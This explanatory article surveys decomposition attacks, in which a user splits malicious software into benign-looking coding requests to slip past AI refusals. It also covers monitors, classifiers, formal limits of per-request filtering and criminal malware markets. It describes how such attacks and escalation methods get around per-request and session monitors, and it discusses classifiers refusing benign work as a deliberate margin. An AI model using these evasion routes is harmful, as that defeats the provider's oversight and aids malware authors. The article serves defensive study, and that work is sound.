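# Harmful software assembled from individually benign coding requests

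## What it means to build harmful software from benign requests

In the study of AI misuse, decomposition is the division of a harmful task into requests that each look benign. A person who wants malicious software, and expects an AI system to refuse to write it, can ask for its components one at a time and combine them elsewhere. A component is a piece of software or a service that does one job within a larger system, and many components of malicious programs are also used in legitimate ones. This is a problem for companies that provide AI models because one of their main safeguards is per-request refusal, in which the system decides whether to help based on the present request alone. Researchers disagree more about what should supplement that safeguard than about whether decomposition gets past it. The candidates are systems that track a whole conversation, a whole account, or the capabilities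 a user has built up.

### Coding agents and what they carry over

An AI coding agent is a language model that can act on a computer as well as write text. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) describes an agent as essentially a model in a loop. At each step, the model reads the conversation so far and produces either text or a tool call, such as a command to run. The tool's output is added to the conversation, and the next step begins. For example, according to Anthropic's guide to its agent, Claude Code, a user might ask the agent to fix failing tests, and it may then run the tests, find and read the relevant files, edit them, and run the tests again without further input. A request, meaning one message or instruction to an AI model or agent, can therefore set off dozens of actions.

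The model works only from its context window, the text it can take in at one time. For a coding agent, that includes the conversation, file contents, command output and any standing instructions. When the window fills up, Claude Code summarizes the conversation, and early details may be lost. A session is one continuous conversation or agent run, after which the model normally starts afresh.

Some information carries over from one session to the next. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* describes instruction files that the user writes and notes that the agent writes for itself, such as build commands and the user's preferences. The first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of those notes, whichever comes first, load at the start of each session. Duke University's *Managing Context in Coding Agent Conversations*, a course page about OpenAI's agent Codex, also distinguishes the current conversation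 from facts saved in project files. Users can also reopen an old session with its history intact.

These mechanisms exist for convenience. The notes are stored on the user's own machine, cover a single project, and describe how that project works. They don't record everything a person has asked for, so a model that receives a request in a new session, in a new project, usually can't connect it to what the same person asked for the day before.

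### The layers of protection

Pramod and colleagues say an agent typically has two layers of defence, the model's own safety training and an external monitor. Providers list more layers. For its Claude Fable 5 model, for example, Anthropic names safety training, classifiers, access controls and offline monitoring.

Developers use safety training to teach a model to decline harmful requests, a safeguard known as trained refusal. Pramod and colleagues call this layer brittle because researchers have found many ways around it. It is also only loosely a per-request safeguard, since a model in a long session can consider earlier messages when deciding whether to continue. It judges a request in isolation only when nothing else in the session is relevant.

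Classifiers are separate AI systems that sort traffic into permitted and forbidden. An input classifier checks what the user sends, and an output classifier checks what the model writes. Anthropic found that an answer can look harmless without the question that prompted it, so it replaced the two with a single classifier that checks the output in the context of its input. According to the trade outlet SC Media, Fable is screened in two stages. The first examines the model's internal activations (the numbers the network computes on the way to its answer), and the second is a classifier. The safeguards can block a cybersecurity task or hand it to a less powerful model.

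A monitor is any separate system that reads an AI system's traffic and flags or blocks suspected misuse, so these classifiers are monitors too. Other monitors review traffic afterward. Anthropic has described combining real-time classifiers that block misuse with more powerful offline classifiers that search for attempts to defeat the safeguards. Offline classifiers can analyze each case more thoroughly but may detect misuse too late, since stolen data can't be recalled. For decomposition, the most important property of a monitor is whether it is stateful, meaning that it keeps information from earlier requests and uses it to judge later ones.

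The last layer concerns the person making the requests. A provider can suspend an account, and it can also decide in advance who gets access to what. Vetting gives it some knowledge of who is asking, which the requests themselves don't contain. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are one model with identical parameters. Fable is available to the general public and has extra safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos has looser ones and is available to vetted users. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the November versions keep that division, and organisations can apply for the looser one. Before launching its Astra model, OpenAI likewise planned to open advanced cybersecurity work to a group of testers first. It also described training the model to refuse harmful requests more reliably,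 and monitoring that can stop activity that may be unauthorised.

### Decomposition and its neighbours

Pramod and colleagues formally define decomposition. Let *h* be a harmful aim, and let a user split it into a sequence of requests *q*₁, …, *q*ₖ. The sequence is a decomposition attack if the requests together suffice to accomplish *h* but no single request does. The harmful tasks in their benchmark come from an earlier dataset, DecomposedHarm. Each consists of three to thirteen requests, with a median of seven.

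The formal definition of a benign request differs slightly from the everyday one. A request that is far from enough to cause harm by itself may still look suspicious, and a filter can then stop it. An attacker needs every request to be both insufficient for harm and innocent-looking. How often real tasks can be split into such requests is an empirical question.

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, add a second model to the picture. Their attacker has access to a strong model that refuses harmful requests, and also runs a weak model that refuses nothing. The weak one may be an open-weight model, meaning one whose parameters anyone can download and run without the developer's oversight. The attacker takes the difficult but innocent-looking questions to the strong model and leaves the weak one to put the answers together. This leads to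 a measure of what the strong model contributed. Misuse uplift is how much more of a harmful task someone completes with a strong model than with a weak, unrestricted one, and for a set of tasks *T* Brown and colleagues write it as

Δ(*T*) = *r*_attack(*T*) − *r*_weak(*T*),

where each *r* is the share of the tasks completed correctly. If the weak model alone manages 20 tasks in 100 and the attacker with both models manages 60, the uplift is 40 percentage points. If the weak model alone manages all 100, the uplift is zero, and the strong model's refusals protect nobody from those tasks, however often it refuses. Experiments that use easy tasks therefore reveal little about what a safeguard is worth.

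Three other kinds of attack resemble decomposition. A jailbreak, in the narrow sense, gets a model to answer an openly harmful request. Anthropic uses the word more broadly, for unusual ways of prompting a model that bypass its safeguards, and decomposition might count as a jailbreak in that sense. The narrow sense is more useful here because it separates attacks that need different defences. A successful jailbreak leaves harmful content in the question or the answer, where a good enough classifier could find it.

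In gradual escalation, a user persuades the model over a conversation that starts harmlessly and moves towards something the model would have refused at the outset. Brown and colleagues test Crescendo, a well-known method of this type, and class it as a multi-turn jailbreak. The conversation still ends with an openly harmful answer, whereas a decomposed task can be completed without one.

In decomposition the adversary is the user, whereas in prompt injection it is a third party who hides instructions in material that the agent reads during its work, such as an email or a web page. The agent follows these instructions as if they came from its user. The user is then a victim, or at least a bystander, so checking the user's account for signs of bad intent would not identify the adversary.

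### The same code, with and without consent

Decomposition works on software because so much code is dual-use, meaning useful for both legitimate and harmful purposes. For example, a remote access trojan, which lets a criminal control a stranger's computer, shares most of its functions with the remote administration tools that a company's technicians use on employees' computers. The difference is whether the computer's owner has consented. Most of the code doesn't reflect that consent, so a programmer would write a shared function in much the same way for either program.

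Anthropic's published rules for Fable 5's classifiers put the two at opposite ends of a four-step scale. Remote access trojans are prohibited, along with other malware, while general IT and network administration counts as benign. Between them are two dual-use categories. The riskier one includes penetration testing (attacking a system with permission to find its weaknesses). Anthropic writes that context separates legitimate work in this category from harmful work, specifically who is doing it and under what authorisation. A classifier can't verify a claim of authorisation from the text. For now, Anthropic blocks such work on Fable 5. It also keeps what it calls a safety margin, a band of benign and low-risk requests that the classifiers block out of caution, including some from honest users.

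A monitor that cannot observe consent must rely on intent signals and capability signals. Intent signals are evidence of what the user is trying to achieve, such as a stated purpose or an interest in somebody else's machine. Capability signals are evidence of what the user has obtained so far, whatever the stated purpose. Intent signals are easy to fake, and a careful user may give none. Capability signals are harder to hide from anyone who can view all the requests, but developers of legitimate administration software produce them too. At least for code this ambiguous, neither kind of signal is enough on its own to determine whether the user intends harm.

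### Where the harm may become visible

The first sign of harm may be the request itself. An explicit request for a remote access trojan, for example, is enough evidence to refuse. Decomposing the task into benign requests is meant to remove that evidence, and several researchers argue formally that judging requests one at a time cannot make up for the loss.

Session-level judgment considers everything in one session together, so a combination of requests can count against a user even if each would pass alone. Timing matters as well as accuracy. Pramod and colleagues define a harm window that opens when the agent first commits to anything harmful and closes when it carries out the overall goal. In one of their example transcripts, the window runs from message 25 to message 68. A flag at message 1 would have interrupted work that was still innocent, and a flag at message 71 would have come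 after the damage. The median window in their decomposition transcripts is much shorter, at 10 messages. In those transcripts, the agent itself carries out the harmful act, but a person who only collects code from the agent may run the finished program weeks later, in which case the session may contain no harmful act.

When someone spreads the requests over several sessions, the pattern is visible only through account-level judgment, which covers all the sessions of one user or account. Brown and colleagues propose a defence of this type that reviews a user's stored requests and answers and blocks the user once the accumulated evidence points to misuse. They argue that providers need it because, according to the companies' own threat reports, real offenders already spread their work over many innocuous requests. The defence assumes a stable account or identifier, and they acknowledge that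 attackers may change accounts.

The fourth place is the user's own machine. A coding agent working there sends its provider whatever it reads and runs, because its tool results enter the conversation. But the provider receives nothing from work the user does by hand or with an open-weight model. If the user first combines the components that way, the provider never receives the finished program and has to infer it from the parts it supplied.

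### How to measure a monitor

Most monitors give each case a suspicion score and flag those at or above a threshold that the provider picks. Suppose a monitor scores nine sessions from 1 to 10. Four are harmful and score 9, 7, 6 and 3. Five are benign and score 8, 4, 2, 2 and 1. With the threshold at 6, the monitor flags three of the four harmful sessions and one of the five benign ones. Its recall, the share of harmful cases that it flags, is 75%. Its false-positive rate, the share of benign cases that it wrongly flags, is 20%. Raising the threshold to 9 removes the false alarm but cuts recall to 25%.

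AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that a monitor scores a random harmful case above a random benign one, and it doesn't depend on a fixed threshold. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The nine sessions make 20 pairs of one harmful and one benign session. The harmful session scores higher in 16 of them, so the AUC is 0.8.

These figures can make a monitor look more useful than it would be in practice, because misuse is common in a benchmark and rare in ordinary traffic. If 100 of a million sessions are harmful, a monitor with 75% recall and a 10% false-positive rate, the ceiling that Pramod and colleagues set in their tests, flags 75 harmful sessions and 99,990 benign ones. A reviewer would read more than 1,300 flagged sessions for each harmful one. Providers work with far lower rates. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that an earlier classifier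 system refused 0.38% of production traffic, and counts even that, together with 23% extra computation, as a limit on the system's practical use. At a false-positive rate of 0.38%, the same million sessions would produce about 3,800 false alarms, or about 50 for each harmful session caught. AUC covers every possible threshold, including many that produce too many false positives for any provider to use, so a monitor with a high AUC may catch little misuse at the usable thresholds. Pramod and colleagues therefore report recall at a fixed limit on false positives.

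## Formal arguments about judging each request alone

The argument that refusing individual requests cannot prevent a harmful combined result predates today's coding agents. In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) treat a safeguard as a function on text. The provider chooses a set *P* of permitted strings. The filter passes a string unchanged if it belongs to *P*, and otherwise replaces it with a permitted one, such as a refusal. They call this censorship, whether the filter applies to requests or to answers.

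One formal argument against judging each request alone is that no filter can reliably determine what a program does. A second, which matters more for decomposition, is that a user can build a forbidden string out of permitted ones even if the filter classifies every string correctly.

### The appeal to undecidability

A provider may want to forbid programs because of what they do, however their code is written. Rice's theorem, a 1953 result in the theory of computation, rules out a general procedure for this. It applies to Turing machines, which are idealised computers with unlimited memory. For any property of behaviour that some of these machines have and others lack, no algorithm can always determine correctly from a machine's description whether the machine has it. Behaving like malware is such a property.

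Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't strictly apply, because real computers have limited memory and models read and write texts of limited length. They treat it as a sign that the problem is hard in practice, and point to virus detection, where malware writers try to hide what their programs do. Even for idealised machines, the theorem rules out a filter that is right about every possible program, but not one that is right about nearly all the programs people submit, or one that errs only by refusing too much.

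Undecidability also has little to do with decomposition, because even a perfect judge of programs would correctly classify a harmless component as harmless and let it through.

### The argument from composition

The second complaint rests on compositionality, the principle that the meaning of a complex expression comes from its parts and the way they fit together. Glukhov and colleagues write a forbidden string as *w* = *S*({*e*₁, …, *e*ₙ}), where each *e* is a permitted expression and *S* is the structure that joins them. Their examples include ransomware and a keylogger, a program that records what somebody types. With its assumptions written out, the argument runs as follows:

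1. The harmful program consists of components that are harmless individually.
2. The filter decides about each request from that request alone, so it treats the same request the same way whoever sends it.
3. Legitimate users need the components, so the provider allows requests for them.
4. The user can send the requests in separate contexts.
5. Somebody can supply *S* and join the components.

If all of this holds, the user can obtain the harmful program, and a more accurate filter on single requests wouldn't help. A provider that judges each request alone can prevent this only by refusing components that legitimate users need. Glukhov and colleagues consider an extreme version, in which the model answers only from pre-approved templates and the provider checks every combination of answers in advance. They doubt that the checking would be practical, and the model would be little more than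 a lookup table.

The core logical argument is very short. In *Safety is Non-Compositional*, Spera (2026) describes one agent with capability *u*₁, another with capability *u*₂, and a rule by which the two capabilities together yield a forbidden result *f* that neither agent can reach alone. *Capability Safety as Datalog* (2026) gives a proof of a few lines from the single rule *p*₁ ∧ *p*₂ ⇒ *q*, meaning that *p*₁ and *p*₂ together give *q*. Spera concedes that the observation isn't new to logicians and that security researchers have studied such combinations for decades.

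A more encouraging result for defenders in the same framework is that a simple algorithm, given a complete list of the rules by which capabilities combine, finds everything that a set of capabilities can lead to. Its running time grows only in proportion to the size of the list. The main obstacle for a monitor that tracks what each user has obtained would therefore be compiling the list, not computation, since nobody has catalogued all the ways in which ordinary functions combine into malware.

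Benchmarks published in 2026 turn the argument into a test for individual tasks. In symbols, the condition that Pramod and colleagues set for a decomposition is

⋃ᵢ *q*ᵢ ⊨ *h*, and *q*ᵢ ⊭ *h* for every *i*,

where *h* is the harmful aim, each *q* is a request and ⊨ means "is enough to accomplish". Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, add that every step must be benign in isolation. They also require that the whole task be harmful in itself, that it need a sequence of dependent steps, and that it be too hard for a weak model without safeguards. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, turn similar conditions into experimental checks. The protected service must refuse the whole task, and the attacker's own model must fail at it, so that any success counts as misuse uplift.

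### Whether every harmful program divides

Every program trivially divides into harmless parts, because its text is made of single characters and no useful model could refuse to write a letter. But as Glukhov and colleagues note, someone who can put the letters in the right order already has the program. Dividing the program more finely makes the parts look more harmless but leaves more of the work in *S*. An attacker needs a division coarse enough to save effort and fine enough that every part passes, and no theorem guarantees that such a division exists.

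Kothamasu and colleagues suspect that some harmful tasks in earlier benchmarks cannot be divided cleanly, because a step still reveals the purpose or because nobody would work in that order. They therefore wrote by hand 101 templates designed to be divisible and generated 253 tasks from them. Steps that were neutral in the abstract still became recognisably harmful once they contained concrete names and values, so the researchers added another stage of rewriting. After this, three guard models (classifiers trained to label text as safe or unsafe) classified each step separately and labelled about 97% of the steps benign. Tasks have six steps on average, so if the flags fell at random, about one task in six would contain a flagged step.

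Sun and colleagues measured how often refused programming tasks could be completed through separate requests, using synthetic tasks. They started with 491 small cybersecurity programming tasks, all of which the commercial screening models refused when asked outright. An open-weight model with its refusals removed planned one request per required component, and the protected service received each request once. For 262 tasks (53%), both the components and the program assembled from them worked. In the other 229, something in the components or the assembly failed its tests. A second try might have succeeded on some of these, so 53% is probably a low figure for this set of tasks. It is not an estimate for real malware, because every task had two to six separately testable parts from the start.

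### Who joins the parts

The user must know *S* and which components to ask for. Glukhov and colleagues call this a strong assumption that may not always hold. On the most natural reading, the person who joins the parts is a competent programmer, and the model mostly saves them time.

They already recognized that the user might get around the requirement by learning the structure from the model itself. The experiment by Sun and colleagues weakens the requirement further, because the open-weight model did the planning and the joining, though it had failed at all 262 tasks when working alone. For small programs, then, freely available software can supply the skill needed to join the parts. Larger programs may be different, since six parts is not many and fitting parts together tends to get harder as their number grows.

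### Measuring information over many answers

When each answer is harmless on its own, judging answers one at a time misses the harm they can do together. *Breach by a Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2025) instead measures what someone learns from all the answers combined. It distinguishes two kinds of adversary. A security adversary tries to force the model to produce a particular forbidden output, and either succeeds or fails. An inferential adversary tries to work out a forbidden answer, whether or not the model ever states it, and can partly succeed.

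For a forbidden question *q* with correct answer *a*\*, they define impermissible information leakage as

IIL = *p*(*a*\* | *h*, *q*) × log [ *p*(*a*\* | *h*, *q*) / *p*(*a*\* | *q*) ],

where *p* is the adversary's confidence in the answer and *h* is the record of the exchanges with the model. If the adversary's confidence rises from 0.1 to 0.9, the leakage is 0.9 × ln 9, or about 1.98. A rise from 0.001 to 0.009 is also ninefold, but the leakage is only 0.02, because the adversary still has almost no idea of the answer. The factor in front of the logarithm is there to separate these cases. In their own trial, on multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge, decomposition extracted more than a common jailbreak method did.

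A defence in this framework limits the expected leakage of any single answer to ε, in the worst case over the adversaries and questions considered. Glukhov and colleagues then bound the total leakage over *k* answers in separate contexts, where the defence can't take earlier answers into account. Under an independence condition, the total is at most *k*ε. Without that condition, the bound includes an extra term for what the answers reveal jointly. To keep the total to 0.7, a provider would have to limit each answer to 0.1 over seven answers, or to 0.001 over 700.

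The model for this is differential privacy, a way of publishing statistics while limiting what anyone can learn about one person in the data. Researchers developed it after finding that removing names from data sets didn't protect people whose details appeared in several places. The figure *k*ε is an upper limit on how much a defence of this kind could leak, and real conversations may leak far less.

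A second theorem shows that such a defence also limits what an honest user can learn from the model. The limit is loose if the user's question has little to do with the forbidden knowledge, but tends to be tight if that knowledge would also answer the question, as it often would for a developer of remote administration tools. No provider could calculate ε for malware, since that would require the set of all harmful programs and an account of what every adversary already believes. The theorem is therefore better read as an explanation of where safety and usefulness conflict.

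Sun and colleagues derive a trade-off for software that does produce numbers. In their model, honest users request the same components as attackers, and nothing the defender can observe distinguishes the two. Blocking one necessary component is enough to stop a task, but the defender must then block everybody who asks for it. If attackers get one try, the lowest success rate that the defender can guarantee across all tasks is

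max(0, 1 − *B*/*D*),

where *B* is the expected number of honest requests blocked and *D* is the number the defender would have to block to stop every task. They work through a case with 91 tasks, 365 components and one honest request for each component. Here *D* is 91, so stopping every task means refusing 25% of the honest requests, and halving the attackers' success means refusing 12.5%.

Those percentages cover only honest requests for the components in question, which may be a small part of a provider's traffic. If they were 2% of it, refusing a quarter of them would add about 0.5 percentage points to the overall refusal rate, which is more than the 0.38% refusal rate of Anthropic's earlier classifier system. A better classifier can't improve the trade-off, because the formula already assumes the defender recognises every component perfectly. Only evidence about who is asking, or which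 requests belong together, could improve it.

### Refusal as friction

None of these results shows that an imperfect filter is useless, and neither does a theorem by Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*. They prove, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that for some models no filter much faster than the model itself can separate harmful prompts from innocent ones. They concede that the models they constructed for the proof behave in a contrived way, so the theorem doesn't determine how well filters work on the models people use. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) accepts that model-level defences can substantially reduce successful attacks, and objects only to using them as the sole security boundary.

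A filter that refuses few individual requests might still interrupt many attempts at a task that needs several. Suppose a task needs seven requests, the median in the decomposition data that Pramod and colleagues use, and the system refuses each request independently with probability 0.1. All seven pass with probability 0.9⁷, or about 0.48, so the system interrupts more than half of first attempts. For the shortest tasks in the data, which need three requests, 73% of attempts would pass, and for the longest, which need thirteen, 25% would.

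However, a filter that considers only the request would also refuse 10% of honest requests for the same components. If it refused only 0.38%, all seven requests would pass 97% of the time.

The least realistic assumption in the calculation is that refusals are independent. Without it, a refusal rate of 0.1 per request could let through anywhere from 30% of attempts, if no attempt draws more than one refusal, to 90%, if the system refuses either all seven requests or none. Refusals seem likely to cluster somewhat, since requests for parts of one program often share a subject and vocabulary.

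Refusals also depend more on the request than on chance. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful prompts to four small open-weight models, 20 times each, varying the random settings. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the prompts produced more than one kind of outcome, and the rest produced the same kind every time. If requests for components behave similarly, an average refusal rate of 10% mostly reflects a few components that the model almost always refuses and many that it almost never does. The attacker would then either get every component easily or need one that the model keeps refusing. This is an extrapolation, because Larsen's prompts were openly harmful. Outcomes varied most for borderline prompts, so models might treat component requests less consistently.

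A refused user can also try again. Sun and colleagues show that the chance of obtaining every component approaches one as attempts increase, unless the service always refuses at least one component the task needs. On their assumptions, such a service would also refuse honest users who ask for that component. The 0.48 applies to a first attempt and is a poor guide to eventual success, because the only reliable effect of a refusal is to delay the attacker.

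Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, base an argument for deploying a model on how much time its safeguards add to a harmful project. A red team (people hired to attack a system in order to test it) tries to get harmful requests answered, and the developer records how long it takes. The developer adds this to the time the project would take anyway, and compares the total with estimates of how long people are willing to persist. For example, if a project takes 20 days with an unrestricted model and the person would give up after 30, safeguards prevent the project only if they add more than 10 days. Account bans count as additional time, because the person has to obtain another account.

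By this argument, imperfect refusal has a definite value, but perhaps only a small one against decomposed software. Clymer and colleagues consider novices with less than $30,000 who attempt large-scale harm over weeks or months. They say their argument is difficult to justify where a few requests can cause significant harm, and seven requests for ordinary functions seem to be such a case. They also describe their calculation as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters.

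Refusals are more useful if the provider records them. In the seven-request example, 52% of first attempts include at least one refusal, and a provider that keeps records can link each of those attempts to an account. But an honest developer who needs the same seven components would be refused just as often, so these records could justify a closer look at an account but hardly a ban.

### Whether safety is a property of the model

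In *AI safety is not a model property*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) reach a similar conclusion without theorems. They argue that whether an output is safe depends mostly on the context in which someone uses it, and that an adversary can leave that context out of the request. Their main example is a phishing email, which may be an ordinary message about a deadline with a link in it. The malicious part is the page behind the link, which the model never receives. A model could avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write emails. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that defences against misuse should mainly be outside the model, for example in the scanners that check incoming mail.

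Narayanan and Kapoor's claim is mostly about misuse, and they grant exceptions. These include content that is harmful whatever anyone does with it, such as child sexual abuse material, and copyrighted text that a model has memorised. They originally listed intimate images made without the subject's consent as well, but withdrew the example after a reader pointed out that a model can't tell whether the subject consented. Many developers ban all nude images anyway, and Narayanan and Kapoor consider that a worthwhile trade because it hinders honest users much less than a ban on emails would. They also say that training models to refuse has some use.

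The correction about intimate images gives their critics a counterargument. If a blanket refusal can be justified even when the model lacks the context, then the case for model-level safeguards depends on the tradeoffs in each domain. Cullen O'Keefe (2024) makes a similar argument in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, writing that some interventions make sense at the level of the model and others at the level of the system or its deployment, and that blanket statements against either are unhelpful.

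The strongest version of the reply appeals to a model's inability to do harm. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) includes an "inability" safety case, in which a developer argues that a model is safe in some respect because it lacks the capability to do the harm. Such a model is safe in that respect in every context, however the requests are arranged, so Narayanan and Kapoor's slogan is too strong for these cases. But the reply doesn't help much with ordinary software components, because a model that couldn't write them would be a poor coding agent.

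For dual-use code, Narayanan and Kapoor's position therefore holds up fairly well against the objection. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) takes the same view from the tradition of system safety engineering, concluding that AI models "cannot be safe in isolation". Narayanan and Kapoor expected reviewing accounts after the fact to be technically far easier than building safety into a model. An account may contain hundreds of requests, and investigators can sometimes start from a past attack and use it as evidence of intent. They added that developers disclosed so little that nobody outside the companies had reliable evidence of how well such monitoring worked.

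## How criminal software markets divide the work

Criminals divided harmful projects among specialists long before coding agents existed. In these markets, several suppliers each sell one part and the buyer puts the parts together. The argument from composition assumes that harmful software separates into parts that different people can supply, and that somebody can join them. Research on the markets offers real-world evidence about both assumptions. It also gives some idea of which suppliers know what they are contributing to, and which parts are hard to replace.

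### Rented infections and rented exploits

Pay-per-install, in which a criminal pays a service to put a program on other people's computers, was one of the first of these trades that researchers measured closely. *Measuring Pay-per-Install* (Caballero, Grier and colleagues, 2011) describes three roles. Clients pay for a number of installations of a program they want to spread, and don't learn how the computers were infected. Providers run the service, and many also use affiliates to reach the victims. Affiliates do this by whatever means they have and earn a commission on each infected computer, but they don't choose which programs are installed.

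Between August 2010 and February 2011, the researchers infiltrated four of these services with software that collected the files they distributed. They downloaded over a million files, containing 9,153 distinct programs. They compared the programs collected in August with a security company's list of the 20 most common malware families (groups of closely related programs). Twelve of the families appeared among those programs, five did not, and the other three seemed to be generic labels. So the criminals behind most of the leading malware of the time were customers of such services, though the comparison doesn't show what share of their infections they bought.

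Installations in the United States and Britain cost $100 to $180 per thousand, and those in the least popular regions, mostly in Asia, cost $7 to $8. Buyers could choose between services. Of the 20 malware families seen most often in August, seven were distributed through more than one service, though some of those were kits that several unrelated criminals may have used.

Grier, Ballard and colleagues (2012), in *Manufacturing Compromise*, examined a narrower specialism, breaking into computers through flaws in their web browsers. They took 77,000 malicious web addresses from Google and a crowdsourced blacklist. The addresses led to more than 10,000 distinct programs, which the researchers ran in a contained environment and sorted into families. At least 32 malware families spread this way, through a handful of exploit kits, which are packages of ready-made attacks on browsers. One kit,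 Blackhole, accounted for 29% of the addresses.

Blackhole's author also rented out servers with the kit already running, for up to $500 a month including hosting and updates. Customers needed no knowledge of browser flaws, only malware to install and a supply of visitors. One of the services that dealt in visitors offered website owners between $0.80 and $3.00 per thousand visits of any quality, without specifying what the visits were for, and sent the visitors to Blackhole. Buying traffic is a normal part of online advertising, so some of the website owners may not have known what they were contributing to. Their position is about the closest in these studies to that of a model that answers one innocent-looking request.

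### Profit centres and support centres

*Framing Dependencies Introduced by Underground Commoditization* (Thomas, Huang and colleagues, 2015) surveys earlier research and divides the trade into profit centres and support centres. Profit centres bring in money from victims, for example by selling them counterfeit goods or emptying their bank accounts. Support centres sell to other criminals and couldn't survive without money from profit centres.

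A spammer who advertises fake designer handbags on Twitter, for example, buys accounts in bulk from a merchant. That merchant depends on other people for internet connections, phone numbers, and workers who solve the puzzles that websites use to block automated sign-ups. Somebody else provides the domain name and the hosting. An affiliate programme takes the order, processes the customer's card, has a manufacturer ship the bag, and pays the spammer a share. Such a scam may involve a dozen parties, whereas early spammers had to do everything themselves.

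Thomas and colleagues argue that buying parts also makes criminals vulnerable, because a business that relies on a dozen suppliers can fail if it loses one it can't replace. They still considered it an open question whether commoditization, the turning of criminal skills into standard goods, had spread widely among criminals.

### How much is really for sale

*Plug and Prey?* (van Wegberg, Tajalizadehkhoob and colleagues, 2018) used data from eight anonymous online markets between 2011 and 2017, including Silk Road and AlphaBay. It started from transaction cost economics, a theory of when a business makes something itself and when it buys it. In this theory, the choice depends largely on how specific the item is to one buyer. Strangers can trade an item in a single anonymous sale if one supplier's version is as good as another's. If the item has to fit one buyer's needs, both sides take on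 more risk, so the theory predicts that they will deal through contracts or closed groups, or that the buyer will make the item in-house. Anonymous markets should therefore attract the criminal goods that have become standard.

From earlier research, van Wegberg and colleagues listed 13 components that criminal businesses need. They used a classifier to sort about 44,000 listings, and counted customer reviews as a minimum number of sales. They found goods for sale to other criminals in ten categories:

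| Category | Listings | Revenue, 2011–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Cash-out | 12,125 | $7,864,318 |
| Websites | 664 | $286,405 |
| Email | 550 | $97,280 |
| Phone | 261 | $74,587 |
| Malware | 310 | $57,598 |
| Botnets (networks of infected computers) | 125 | $46,904 |
| Exploits | 115 | $17,603 |
| Remote access trojans | 105 | $16,070 |
| Malicious phone apps | 144 | $12,815 |
| Hosting | 20 | $1,182 |

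Cash-out, which means turning a crime into money, brought in 93% of the revenue. The best-selling cash-out listings offered card details, and others offered bank logins or currency exchange. The five categories that consist mainly of malicious software (malware, botnets, exploits, remote access trojans and phone apps) brought in about $151,000 over six years, or less than 2% of the revenue.

These figures are rough, because the classifier's average recall across categories was 76% and the researchers deliberately kept their sales estimates low. But even if the true figure for malicious software were ten times higher, it would be a tiny fraction of the more than $1 billion that ransomware earned in 2016, according to the FBI.

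Van Wegberg and colleagues found that gap puzzling. The parts of a ransomware business seemed to be on sale, so the profits should have drawn many more people to buy and assemble them. They infer that some necessary parts are hard to outsource. They found no offers for three of the 13 components, including customer support, which for ransomware means guiding an inexperienced victim through the payment. In other categories, sellers covered only niches. The most standard services, such as rented attacks that flood a website with traffic, seemed to attract mainly amateurs attacking other individuals. Thomas and colleagues cite leaked records from one such service, whose 300-plus customers had bought 48,000 attacks.

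Another explanation is that much of the trade took place elsewhere, on closed forums or in languages other than English. Van Wegberg and colleagues acknowledge that their data would not include it. Their conclusion, that commoditization is "a spottier phenomenon" than earlier writers assumed, is best supported for the anonymous markets they measured.

If these findings are right, a novice couldn't start a criminal business just by buying cheap parts. The ability to combine parts and get custom work done seems to have been scarcer than the parts themselves. A coding agent can do some of both, so it may add most where the markets were weakest. It would add less for generic tools, which were already cheap. The median asking price of a remote access trojan was $5.41, although buyers had little assurance that a trojan at that price worked.

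### The trade in 2025 and 2026

By the mid-2020s many ransomware gangs had adopted the affiliate arrangement that spammers used earlier. A core group maintains the software, affiliates carry out the attacks, and the two split the ransom. Affiliates can buy access to a victim's network from someone else. Europol, the European Union's police agency, devoted its 2025 threat assessment to the trade in stolen data and access, according to a summary in eucrim, a journal of European criminal law. Infostealers are one source of such data. These programs copy saved passwords and other credentials from infected computers, and their developers commonly rent them out.

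In its *Internet Organised Crime Threat Assessment (IOCTA) 2026*, Europol blames encryption, proxies and AI for the expansion of cybercrime. The assessment covers developments during 2025 and has one chapter on what enables cybercrime and another on the infrastructure behind online fraud (Riehle, *IOCTA 2026*, 2026). The security company CybelAngel reports that Europol counted more than 120 active ransomware variants in 2025 (*Europol Predicts Cybercrime 'Velocity Gap' Will Widen in 2026*, 2026). Variants may share developers and suppliers, so the count can't be used to tell how many separate organisations were behind them.

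Police have increasingly targeted the suppliers. Operation Endgame is a series of international actions against services that ransomware gangs depend on. In November 2026, it targeted Gootloader, CastleRAT and StealC. Otto (2026), in *International operation dismantles malware networks, exposes 6.4 million stolen credentials*, describes these as loaders (programs that install other programs), remote access trojans and infostealers that give ransomware gangs access to corporate networks.

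Gootloader spread through infected websites, and the Dutch police report in *Internationale actie maakt netwerken van cybercriminelen onschadelijk* (2026) that an infection eventually led to a ransomware attack. SocGholish, a target of the operation in June, also spread through websites. Palmer (2026) reports in *Operation Endgame Disrupts Network Linked to Major Ransomware Gang* that investigators removed it from 15,000 sites with links to the hacking group Evil Corp. Criminals were evidently still separating the work of reaching victims from the work of making money from them, a division that Caballero and colleagues measured in 2010.

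### Which parts give the purpose away

The components in these studies fall into three groups, according to who else buys them.

Some of what criminals need is ordinary. Millions of other people also need domain names, web hosting, websites and written text. Thomas and colleagues describe spammers who hired freelancers to write articles for $2 to $4 each, and concede that this labour market isn't explicitly malicious. Van Wegberg and colleagues found standard virtual servers among the best-selling hosting offers. An offer of hosting on an anonymous drug market is suspicious only because of where it appears, and somebody who asks a coding agent for help with a web server gives no such clue.

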